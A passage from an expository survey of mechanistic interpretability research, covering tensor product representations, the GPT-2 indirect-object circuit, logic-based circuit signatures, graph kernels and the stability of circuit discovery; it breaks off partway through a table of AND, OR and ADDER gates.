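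Directions from one domain often worked poorly in another. Adding a correction vector to the activations helped, but each cell had its own correction, so choosing the right one required knowing the answer. In some cases the correction alone predicted the numbers better than the uncorrected activation did. On a collection of real documents, the method worked better for texts that resembled the training texts.

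The grid brings the description closer to a relation with several arguments, but it provides facts like `cell(berlin, 2, 2)`. To turn this into `lives_in(jose, berlin)`, someone must supply the meaning of the second row and the second column. However, relations with similar meanings have similar positions in the subspace, so the numbers partly reflect meaning as well as order.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

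A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in the 1980s, can store several pairs in one vector. Each item of content (a filler) and each place it can occupy (a role) has its own vector. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector binds the two, and adding the results for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole.

Suppose that the fillers are Italy = (2, 1) and France = (0, 3), and the roles are Greg's home = (1, 0) and Carol's home = (1, 1). Adding the two fillers without roles gives (2, 4) for both versions of the sentence. With roles, the results differ:

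```
                      Greg's     Carol's
                      home       home       sum

original              2  0       0  0       2  0
                      1  0   +   3  3   =   4  3

swapped               0  0       2  2       2  2
                      3  0   +   1  1   =   4  1
```

Recovering a filler is called unbinding. It requires a vector whose dot product with the chosen role is 1 and with every other role is 0. For Greg's home, this vector is (1, −1). Its dot products with the rows of the original sum give (2 − 0, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is Italy. The swapped sum gives (2 − 2, 4 − 1) = (0, 3), which is France. Exact recovery works only if the role vectors are linearly independent, so role vectors with two entries allow at most two roles.

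Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether trained networks contain such sums. They trained an encoder to imitate a network's activations h from a list of fillers f and roles r, where ⊗ is the multiplication above and W and b are learned:

h ≈ W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

For small networks that copy or reverse six numbers, the imitations had an average R² of 0.94. When Zhang and McCoy substituted them for the real activations, the networks produced the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time. They also used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as roles. For these sentences, R² was above 0.90 for models that specialise in representing sentences and above 0.60 for three general language models.

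A linear probe for the subject of a sentence normally has to be trained separately. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated one from the encoder by approximately inverting W, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with the vectors of all the fillers. Since each step is linear, together they form an ordinary linear probe, and changing only the unbinding vector gives the probe for the object. The calculated probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones, and both did worse at the same positions in a sequence.

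### Features that include the role

The same arithmetic gives a reply to the binding argument. The sums in the example are lists of four numbers, so a vector can represent binding. A feature list can too, if its features are specific to roles, such as "Italy is Greg's home" and "Italy is Carol's home". Using such features is propositionalisation applied to activations.

Zhang and McCoy acknowledge that a model could use a separate feature for each pair of filler and role, but object that this needs too many features and loses the connections between them. Their sentences use 77 occupations as subjects or objects and five verbs, so they need 77 × 2 + 5 = 159 role-specific features, compared with 82 fillers and three roles. The gap grows quickly with the number of roles. At this small scale, however, role-specific features work well. Zhang and McCoy built sparse autoencoders with one feature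 for each pair, such as "the subject is an actor", and these reconstructed the activations with an average R² of 0.96.

A good fit therefore does not show that the network uses the same representation of "actor" for subjects and objects. The encoder may also be too flexible to test this. With 20 numbers and six positions, each represented by a vector of 64 entries, the products for all 120 pairs can be linearly independent, and W can then map each product to any vector. Zhang and McCoy also replaced one subject with another, but this does not show a shared representation either, because a list of role-specific features predicts the same change.

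New combinations of fillers and roles provide a better test. If an encoder has seen "chef" only as a subject, a list of separate features gives no basis for predicting the activation for "chef" as an object. A relational description does, because it identifies the filler and the role that the new pair shares with pairs the encoder has already seen. Zhang and McCoy report from an exploratory experiment that their encoders generalise to pairs left out of training.

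### Relations chosen beforehand

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that interpretability needs to identify statements as well as concepts. For example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of the most relevant things a system treats as true, likely or desirable.

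By this standard, a drawback of Li and colleagues' probe is that a researcher must specify every statement in advance. Chalmers considers propositional probes an improvement because they build statements from parts, but calls the method "highly regimented and far from open-ended". The method can combine a known name and a known country in a new way, but it cannot discover that a text is about who owes money to whom unless somebody has already provided detectors for that relation. It also cannot express negation. It assigns every country it detects to some person, so if it detects "Italy" in "Greg has never lived in Italy", it outputs that somebody lives there.

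A thought log would also have to record the system's attitude to each statement, because even a correct `lives_in(greg, italy)` doesn't show whether the system treats the statement as a fact, a supposition or a goal.

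## Clauses learned from the wiring of transformer circuits

A circuit connects several heads or other components, and its connections are already facts that an ILP system could learn from. But researchers usually find circuits one at a time and describe each in its own terms. In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) argue that the field has no shared formal way to state what circuits compute, how they relate to each other, or when two findings are evidence for the same mechanism. They propose treating the interpretation of circuits as a theory that ILP builds from examples.

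### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of a circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples. A short rule solves the task by choosing the name that occurs only once:

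```
answer(N) :- name_at(I,N), not repeated(N).
repeated(N) :- name_at(I,N), name_at(J,N), before(I,J).
```

Wang and colleagues searched for the heads responsible by working backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, has four steps:

1. They ran the model on a sentence and measured how much higher it scored "Mary" than "John".
2. They ran it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names.
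3. They repeated the first run, but replaced what one head sends along a chosen route with what it had sent in the second run.
4. If the lead of "Mary" shrank considerably, they kept the head and looked for other heads that influence it.

They found 26 heads, out of 144 in the model, and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Where its heads attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | from the token after the first "John" to the first "John" | copy information about "John" one place to the right |
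| Induction heads | from the second "John" to the token after the first | signal that "John" is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | from the second "John" to the first | give the same signal by a shorter route |
| Inhibition heads | from the last token to the second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | from the last token to the names, mostly "Mary" | raise the score of the name they attend to |
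| Negative name movers | as for the name movers | lower the score of that name |
| Backup name movers | varies, mostly names | replace the name movers if those are missing |

The groups also influence each other in different ways. Previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads, which determine where those heads attend. Inhibition heads affect the queries of the name movers. Between these two stages, the information travels through values:

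```
feeds_key(previous, induction).
feeds_value(induction, inhibition).
feeds_value(duplicate, inhibition).
feeds_query(inhibition, name_mover).
```

The values mainly carry the position of the first "John". Patching the inhibition heads reduced the lead of "Mary". Altering the position of "John" produced at least 88 per cent of that reduction, while altering the name and keeping the position produced less than 8 per cent. The heads thus pass on a pointer to "John" instead of a copy of the name, a detail that the four facts leave out.

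### How complete the circuit is

The lead of "Mary" stayed within 13 per cent of its normal value of 3.56 when the attention heads outside the circuit were replaced by their average activations and the feed-forward layers were left intact. The often-quoted figure that the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance comes from this result. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer heads in some other groups, came within 3 per cent. An ILP system would receive different facts from these two circuits, although both reproduce the behaviour.

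The larger circuit is still the better explanation in one respect. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from the model, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. They therefore tested the circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from it and from the whole model. The circuit and the model gave similar results when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead.

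The model does not follow the two-clause rule exactly either. Wang and colleagues also added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", to the middle of texts. Both names then occur twice, so the rule gives no answer. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23 per cent of these texts, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repeats, but the model still usually finds the right name when both names are repeated.

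The circuit contains no feed-forward layers. Removing any one of the model's feed-forward layers except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what these layers contribute.

### When two findings are the same mechanism

A circuit for the same task in a larger model would have differently numbered heads, and possibly more of them in each group. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of these attended to the two names. Whether the larger model's circuit counts as the same mechanism depends on which differences matter.

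*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) approaches the question without logic, using an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation before anybody has interpreted either of them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, want clearer standards for what an experiment can establish. By "logic" they mean a procedure for drawing conclusions from evidence, not a set of clauses. It consists of five principles, and a sixth about measurement that applies to all of them. As questions, they are roughly:

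- How much does the finding depend on the way the researchers measured it?
- Is the chosen object, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, the right one for explaining the behaviour?
- Does the network use the information that researchers can read from it?
- What does a component do, beyond making a difference when somebody removes it?
- How do the roles of the components depend on each other?
- What stays the same in other conditions or other networks?

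Hu and colleagues take many of their examples from neuroscience. While a mouse prepares to move, activity in a region in each half of its brain predicts the movement. Researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, and its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. The two regions are therefore partly redundant, and either can restore the other. Neither experiment alone would have shown this, just as a single removal would not have revealed the relation between name movers and their backups.

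Circuits may also not be the right object of study. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s that grouped the activations of recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, into a limited number of states. That work described a network by a table of transitions between these states, without using a circuit.

### Two signatures for each circuit

Aljaafari and colleagues describe each circuit at two levels. The first is a causal functional signature, which characterises what the components do. It draws on causal attribution, which measures how much each component affects the output, and on profiles of the tokens' roles.

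Both kinds of evidence are useful for describing the name movers. Path patching shows that these heads strongly affect the output, but it would show the same for heads that detect the right name in some other way. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the name movers placed an average of 59 per cent of their attention on the indirect object, "Mary". Describing the attended word by its role rather than as "Mary" lets the description apply to sentences about other people. A separate test of the weights showed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

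The second level is an architectural signature, which describes how the components connect. An ILP system learns it from structural predicates that keep their meaning in a model of any size, such as "A feeds B" or "A is in the first third of the layers". Raw counts would not work because they vary too much between models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted circuits for a single copying task from five sizes of the language model Pythia. Based on the percentages it reports, the circuits used to choose its settings had between about 440 and 3,500 connections. A rule such as "has more than 1,000 connections" would sort these circuits by model rather than by task. "Layer 9" has a similar problem, since it is near the end of a 12-layer model but in the first half of a 24-layer one.

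The architectural signatures are clauses, so theta-subsumption can test whether one signature is a more general version of another. The functional signatures then indicate whether circuits with related wiring also do related things.

### A chain and a branch

Two invented circuits illustrate what such a clause can express. Each has four heads and three connections. In the first, the heads form a chain, and in the second, one head feeds two others:

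```
chain:   h1 → h2 → h3 → h4
branch:  h1 → h2,   h1 → h3 → h4

feeds(chain,h1,h2).   feeds(chain,h2,h3).   feeds(chain,h3,h4).
feeds(branch,h1,h2).  feeds(branch,h1,h3).  feeds(branch,h3,h4).
```

The following clauses describe circuits with two and three linked connections:

```
S2:  sig(C) :- feeds(C,X,Y), feeds(C,Y,Z).
S3:  sig(C) :- feeds(C,P,Q), feeds(C,Q,R), feeds(C,R,S).
```

S2 holds for both circuits, because the branch contains h1 → h3 → h4. S3 holds only for the chain. Substituting P for X, Q for Y and R for Z turns S2 into a part of S3, so S2 subsumes S3 and is the more general signature. With the chain as a positive example and the branch as a negative one, Aleph would score S2 at 1 − 1 = 0 and S3 at 1 − 0 = 1.

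A feature vector with the number of heads and the number of connections is (4, 3) for both circuits. An extra column that counts heads with two outgoing connections would be easy to add and would also separate the circuits, because the branch has such a head and the chain doesn't. The advantage of S3 is that it specifies the pattern, a path through four heads, so anyone can look for it in another circuit.

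Counting connections at each head does fail in other cases. Suppose one circuit has a chain of three connections and a separate single connection, while another has two separate chains of two connections. Each circuit has six heads: two with only an outgoing connection, two with only an incoming one, and two with one of each. S3 holds only for the first circuit, so these counts can't predict it. But adding a column for the length of the longest path would distinguish the two circuits.

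### Separation, transfer and two strategies

Aljaafari and colleagues report that their learned signatures separated circuits by structure substantially better than baselines using feature vectors or graph kernels. Graph kernels measure the similarity of two graphs by comparing smaller structures within them. They also report that the signatures support transfer between models of different sizes and between families of architectures.

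The comparison with feature vectors shows an advantage only over vectors with those particular columns, and the chain and branch examples show that the result can depend heavily on a single column. A stricter test would add the conditions from the learned clauses to the vectors as columns. ILP also learns from labelled examples, whereas a graph kernel by itself compares graphs without labels. The fairest comparison would give both methods the same labels and test them on circuits not used for training.

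Transfer between models is the more interesting result for a theory of mechanisms. A list of named heads cannot transfer, because head 9.6 in one model does not correspond to head 9.6 in another. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that clauses could plausibly transfer. In studies of training, tasks and model size, a circuit's algorithm stayed relatively constant while the components that carried it out changed. The early results for GPT-2 medium suggest some caution, because heads in corresponding places may attend to different things.

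The functional signatures showed that the model uses attention heads to copy information in some types of task and feed-forward layers to bind pieces of information together in others. A simple copying task, like the one Makou and colleagues used, presents a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C again, and the model should continue with D. An attention head only has to find D earlier in the text and copy it. Binding, such as pairing people with countries, could involve feed-forward layers because they can respond to a combination of features at one position.

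The contrast is only as reliable as the measured effects of the components. When the feed-forward layers are removed one at a time, nearly all of them seem dispensable, so the indirect-object task looks like pure copying by attention. Removing them together suggests that they are needed. A functional signature for this task would therefore depend on whether the layers were removed singly or together.

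### The choice of predicates

Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *GeoILP*, a collection of tasks for testing ILP, note that a large majority of current systems need an expert to define the form of the rules. For circuits, this choice can decide which differences exist at all. In the example above, S3 separates the chain from the branch, but no clause built only from `feeds` can do the reverse and hold for the branch alone. The obvious candidate is:

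```
sig(C) :- feeds(C,P,Q), feeds(C,P,R), feeds(C,R,S).
```

This also holds for the chain, because Q and R can both stand for h2. The clause also needs the condition `Q \= R`, which requires Q and R to be different heads. If whoever sets up the system leaves out this predicate, the system cannot learn what a branch is.

A related problem is that large circuits satisfy clauses more easily, because adding connections can never make a clause false if it has no negated conditions. Pythia-410M has about 410 components, and its circuit for the copying task has about 3,500 connections, or more than eight per component. Such a circuit almost certainly contains a path of three connections, whatever it computes, so S3 would provide very little information about it, even though the clause's meaning does not depend on the size of the model. Useful signatures for large circuits need more specific conditions,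 such as the type of each component or its relative depth.

The indirect-object circuit contains a path of the same shape as the chain, from previous-token heads through induction and inhibition heads to name movers. Specifying the kind of each connection gives a far more selective clause:

```
sig(C) :- feeds_key(C,P,Q), feeds_value(C,Q,R), feeds_query(C,R,S).
```

In this clause, one head influences where a second attends, the second supplies content to a third, and the third influences where a fourth attends. This is much closer to a mechanism than S3 is. The clause also shows a limit of theta-subsumption, which compares only symbols. S3 is clearly more general, but it does not subsume this clause because `feeds` and `feeds_key` are different symbols. Two research groups could therefore compare their signatures only if they used the same predicates or first translated one vocabulary into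 the other.

### Where the connections come from

The facts about a circuit also come from a search. ACDC, a widely used method, tries removing connections one by one and keeps those whose removal would move the model's output more than a chosen distance from the original. Makou and colleagues found that changing this distance by one step on their scale changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two to three. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes substantial variation even at the same distance, when only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer changes.

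Faster methods estimate the effect of every connection from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in an activation. One of the best, EAP-IG, moves the input in small steps from an altered sentence to the original. It multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose to multiply each step's gradient by the change in that same step:

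EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × average of g₀, …, g_{K−1}

CEAP: g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

For example, suppose an activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and stays at 4 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 3. EAP-IG gives 4 × 2 = 8, even though the activation did not change in the second step, when the output was more sensitive to it. CEAP gives 1 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 4. A difference this large can determine whether a connection enters the circuit, and so whether ILP receives it as a fact. Wu and colleagues drew several samples of prompts for the same task and found that CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

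Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary by re-running the search on resampled data. The overlap (intersection over union) between two such circuits averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable.

Changing the settings had even larger effects. In one task, a Llama model had to complete a range of years with a later year. One version of EAP-IG found a circuit with 28 connections and another found one with 10. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three connections. Yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, each disagreeing on roughly a fifth of the inputs.

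Clauses with variables should tolerate some of this variation. If two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.561, each contains about 72 per cent of the other's connections. Assuming that connections disappear independently, a particular path of three connections in one circuit would also appear in the other with a probability of about 0.72³ = 0.37. Any three linked connections satisfy a clause such as S3, so it can still hold when that path is missing. This advantage over a list of named connections shrinks as the clause becomes more specific.

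The wording of the prompts can also affect the circuit. Wu and colleagues computed separate circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small on a subject-verb agreement task. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing, but they averaged each circuit over a whole dataset, which can hide such differences. If the examples for two tasks also use different templates, ILP may learn clauses that distinguish the templates.

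Such differences can reflect a real change in what the model does. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits from one variant of a task often failed on another. Overlap between circuits poorly predicted which ones would fail. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

Makou and colleagues found the opposite case, in which circuits had different wiring but did the same job. They extracted 75 circuits for the copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare words were systematically larger, so a clause learner could probably tell them from the others. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency groups achieved at least 99 per cent of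 a full circuit's performance. As a control, they trained small networks to use two different procedures, and the same tests detected the difference.

Their study also suggests how to prepare better facts for ILP. Researchers can repeat the search several times, keep only the connections that appear in most runs, and then test the circuit with exactly those connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in Makou and colleagues' experiments. The 87 per cent for the indirect-object circuit also comes from a test that kept whole heads. That result supports the choice of heads, but a clause about `feeds` needs evidence for the individual connections.

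## Comparing circuits without logic, and what wiring leaves out

A clause about a circuit specifies a pattern of connections that the circuit must contain, whereas a graph kernel scores how similar any two circuits are. Aljaafari and colleagues used these scores only as a baseline for their learned clauses, but the scores are also useful on their own. Both kernels and clauses about `feeds` rely on the assumption that two circuits have the same mechanism if and only if they have the same wiring.

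### Counting neighbourhoods

*KEA Explain* (2025), which applies graph kernels to the false statements of language models, describes a kernel as the dot product of two feature vectors, one for each graph. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel fills these vectors by counting labels. The chain (h1 → h2 → h3 → h4) and the branch (h1 → h2 and h1 → h3 → h4) from the discussion of circuit signatures show how it works:

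1. Every head starts with the same label, A.
2. Each head receives a new label, which stands for its old label together with the old labels of the heads it feeds.
3. The second step repeats as often as desired, here once more.
4. The kernel counts the labels in each graph, multiplies the matching counts and adds the products.

```
                  h1   h2   h3   h4    counts
chain,  start     A    A    A    A     A:4
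branch, start     A    A    A    A     A:4

chain,  round 1   B    B    B    C     B:3  C:1
branch, round 1   D    C    B    C     B:1  C:2  D:1

chain,  round 2   E    E    F    G     E:2  F:1  G:1
branch, round 2   H    G    F    G     F:1  G:2  H:1
```

In round 1, B means "feeds one head", C "feeds none" and D "feeds two". In round 2, E is a B that feeds a B, F is a B that feeds a C, G is a C that feeds nothing, and H is a D that feeds a B and a C. Multiplying the two circuits' counts for each shared label gives 4 × 4 = 16 at the start, 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 in round 1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 in round 2, for a total of 24. The same calculation gives 32 for the chain with itself and 28 for the branch with itself, so the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 is 24 / √(32 × 28) = 0.80. If the kernel ignored the direction of the connections, the similarity would be 1, because the branch would then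 also be a line of four heads.

This is a form of propositionalisation. Each label is a column for a relational pattern, and nobody has to choose the patterns beforehand. Because the kernel's labels also encode relations, comparing it with clauses does not compare relations with plain properties.

The labels do miss some patterns that a clause can express. Suppose that each of four heads feeds two of four others. In one circuit, two of the senders feed the same two receivers, and the other two senders feed the remaining two. In another, the eight heads form a ring, so no two senders have both receivers in common. All the senders have the same label in every round, and so do all the receivers, so the kernel gives the two circuits a similarity of 1. This clause holds only for the first:

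```
sig(C) :- feeds(C,P,R), feeds(C,P,S),
          feeds(C,Q,R), feeds(C,Q,S), P \= Q, R \= S.
```

The variables R and S require both senders to reach the same receivers, whereas the labels record only what kind of receiver each sender reaches. More informative starting labels, such as each head's layer, would often separate the circuits too.

### Graphs built from interventions

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, apply kernels to GPT-2 small. They mostly use the indirect-object task, and build each graph as follows:

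1. They pair a prompt with an altered version that breaks the task.
2. They run the altered prompt, but restore the original activation in one place, meaning one layer at one token. The effect of that place is the resulting rise in the correct name's score.
3. They repeat this for 120 places and 100 pairs of prompts.
4. They connect two places if their effects rise and fall together across the prompts, and keep the five strongest connections from each place.

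These connections are correlations, not routes through the network. A second version removes correlations that other places can explain. A third restores two places at once and subtracts the effect of restoring only the first:

w(u → v) = average of (E_{u,v} − E_u)

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri interpret a large value as a sign that v passes on part of u's effect. But if u has no effect and v has an effect of 5 by itself, the value is 5 even if no information flows from u to v. This version would require testing 7,140 pairs of places per prompt, so they tested only selected pairs. In the pairs with the highest correlations, the first place influenced the activation at the second about three times as strongly as in random pairs (0.37 against 0.12), but its measured effect on the output through the second place was no larger.

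The classifiers then had to tell from a graph how the prompts had been altered. In the first test, the alteration either replaced one name or swapped the two names. In the second, both alterations left the same number of occurrences of each name. Each of the other tests had four groups of prompts, drawn from two or three tasks.

| Input to the classifier | Two alterations | Two alterations, equal name counts | Four groups, two tasks | Four groups, three tasks |
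|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cues in the prompt's wording | 100% | 55% | 50% | 76% |
| Effects of single places, no graph | 100% | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman labels | 91% | 100% | 71% | 59% |
| List of connections with their signs | 100% | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| Connections with shuffled targets | 51% | 50% | 26% | 25% |

Shuffling the connections reduces accuracy to chance, so the graphs contain information about the alterations. However, the effects of single places work at least as well as the graphs in every test. In the first test they are also a much shorter input, with 120 numbers against 14,280 possible connections and about 18,500 Weisfeiler-Lehman labels. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri acknowledge that this simple vector is a strong baseline and that claims about circuits need to be tested against it.

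The kernel may do worse than the list of connections because its starting labels include the layer and token position, so every place starts with a unique label. After one round, the label depends on all of the place's connections, so changing any one of them produces an entirely new label. The accuracies are also weak evidence of performance on new tasks. The training and test graphs use different examples, but all of them are resamples from the same two or four groups of prompts.

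### Predicting accuracy on new kinds of picture

Kernels have had more success at a different job. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, use them to predict how well an image classifier will do on a kind of picture it has not seen, such as sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. They extract a circuit for each class, such as "dog", from each familiar kind of picture. A good network should use similar circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in paintings, and different circuits for dogs and horses. Their score is therefore:

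score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

Suppose the circuits for two classes have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to their own counterparts in the other kind of picture, and 0.3 and 0.1 to each other's counterparts. The averages are 0.7 and 0.2, so the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

Banerjee and colleagues computed the score for 48 networks, which combined four designs, four training methods and three ways of preventing overfitting. On PACS, which has the four kinds of picture above, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen kind. Accuracy on new pictures of the familiar kinds had a correlation of 0.73 with it. On two larger collections, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for the score, and 0.68 and 0.62 for accuracy on familiar kinds. The score's correlation also depended on the kernel. On PACS, it was 0.89 with a kernel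 that counts small trees and 0.75 with one based on random walks.

This result is practical and does not require explaining what any circuit does. The score also ranked networks well when the training method was fixed (0.89 to 0.96), so differences between training methods do not fully explain the result.

The theory is less secure. Banerjee and colleagues prove that rankings by their score become stable as the number of kinds of picture grows, but they assume that these rankings match the order of accuracy, and check this assumption on the 48 networks. They also point out that two networks can compute the same function through different circuits, and that only one of them might keep its circuits across kinds of picture. The score would then wrongly rank one above the other, even though both give the same answer to every picture and are therefore equally accurate.

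### Records with fixed fields

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a format between vectors and clauses. Their Manifestation Unit Protocol gives each component a record with fixed fields, which people can search with questions in ordinary language. One example comes from a network that encodes pictures of faces as 512 numbers and reconstructs the faces from them. In shortened form, the record for number 63 is:

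```
E (entity)         Dimension 63
S (semantics)      Wearing_Lipstick, correlation 0.303
R (relationships)  very high correlation with 156 others,
                   including 320, 241 and 310
D (dynamics)       variance 0.0174
G (guidance)       adjust dimension 63 and its correlates
```

The R field can hold facts with two arguments, such as `correlated(63, 320)`, which do not fit in an ordinary feature vector. But the records contain no variables, so they cannot express a general pattern such as "two components that both feed a third". One could convert the records into facts for an ILP system, but R shows only which components are active together, not which influence each other.

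Chouman and colleagues used the format for three kinds of network. The fields E, S, R, D and G stayed the same, but much of what went into them had to change:

| | Face network | Image classifier | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 512 numbers | 224 filters | 144 attention heads |
| Vocabulary for S | 40 facial attributes | 10 classes | functions of attention |
| Measurement for S | correlation | selectivity for a class | attention patterns |
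| Intervention | shift the number | amplify the filter | remove or patch the head |
| Additional field | none | none | T, for measurements such as how strongly a head copies |

The first vocabulary for GPT-2 used parts of speech and grammatical relations, and searches with it found 3 of 16 reference heads. The second used functions such as attending to the indirect object, and searches with it found 13. Since earlier circuit research supplied both the functions and the reference heads, the improvement does not show that the format would reveal an unknown circuit.

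Using more fields did not always help. With only the S and R fields, a search for 30 heads found on average 41 per cent of the known heads in the indirect-object circuit. With all six fields, it found 20 per cent, about the same as picking 30 of the 144 heads at random (21 per cent). Irrelevant fields hurt the search, much as irrelevant predicates hurt an ILP system.

The records were more useful for the image classifier. Amplifying eight filters that had a given class first in their records changed the network's answer to that class in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 7 per cent for random filters. Amplifying filters chosen by their selectivity, whether or not the class came first, did so in 59 per cent.

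### Different wiring, one computation

In their study of copying circuits, Makou and colleagues directly test whether different wiring means a different mechanism. They keep the task the same and vary only how often the words appear in the training data. They obtain their 75 circuits from five sizes of Pythia, using three sets of prompts for each of four frequency groups and a mixed control group.

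Circuits from different groups were only slightly less alike than circuits from the same group. In the largest model, average overlap was 0.37 between groups and 0.39 within a group. Most of the variation thus appears even when the search runs again on similar prompts.

The transfer test started with the connections common to all five groups, then added those that appeared for only one group and measured how much accuracy improved on that group and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that group and by 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other groups was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the original group. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The connections that seemed specific to rare words therefore help with copying in general.

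They also replaced the activation at the last token of one prompt with the activation from a prompt in another frequency group. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same group. This is limited evidence about the mechanism, because the replacement worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer. It shows that the models represent their answers in the same way for rare and common words, but the models could still compute those answers differently.

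In the control with two known procedures, small transformers had to either copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of the networks, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing feed-forward layers damaged only the lookup. Circuits for the two procedures overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same procedure. The connections specific to one procedure did not help with the other.

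On a subject-verb agreement task, connections again transferred well between frequency groups (94 to 99 per cent), but the circuits for rare words were no longer systematically larger. Each of these circuits includes a given connection at either every token position or none, so two groups of prompts could use the same connection at different positions without the tests revealing it.

These results mean that a kernel's similarity score needs a baseline from repeated searches. Banerjee and colleagues fix the random seeds to make their circuits reproducible, but this doesn't show how much a circuit would change with another sample of the same kind of picture.

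### Sameness through implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, proposes a criterion other than wiring for whether two mechanisms are the same. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Which networks count as equivalent depends on how detailed the interpretation is. If it specifies only inputs and outputs, all networks that solve the task are equivalent, whereas specifying every weight means that no two different networks are equivalent.

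Nobody can list all implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample them. To compare two networks, they alter components outside each network's circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own altered version or to those of the other network. Two activation spaces count as similar if a linear transformation can approximately turn each into the other.

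If both networks use the same algorithm, the altered version should be closer only about half the time. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds, each with two checks, and s is the number of checks in which the altered version was closer. For example, in 100 rounds (200 checks), s = 120 gives a score of 1 − |1.2 − 1| = 0.8, while s = 200 gives 0.

The score was tested on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Six solutions were written in RASP, a language for describing transformers as programs. Four sort the list and two count. Each solution had 100 implementations with different designs and weights. Implementations of the same solution scored high when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting solutions but only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions,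 so the score also reflects broader similarities between algorithms.

For the indirect-object task, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. Similar activations within each family could also explain the scores, whatever algorithms the models use. The method also requires a known circuit to determine which components are safe to alter.

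### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The opposite problem is that identical wiring can carry different mechanisms. Suppose that heads A₁ and A₂ both feed a component B. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which B can combine its inputs. In the table, 1 means that the relevant signal is present:

| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
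|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
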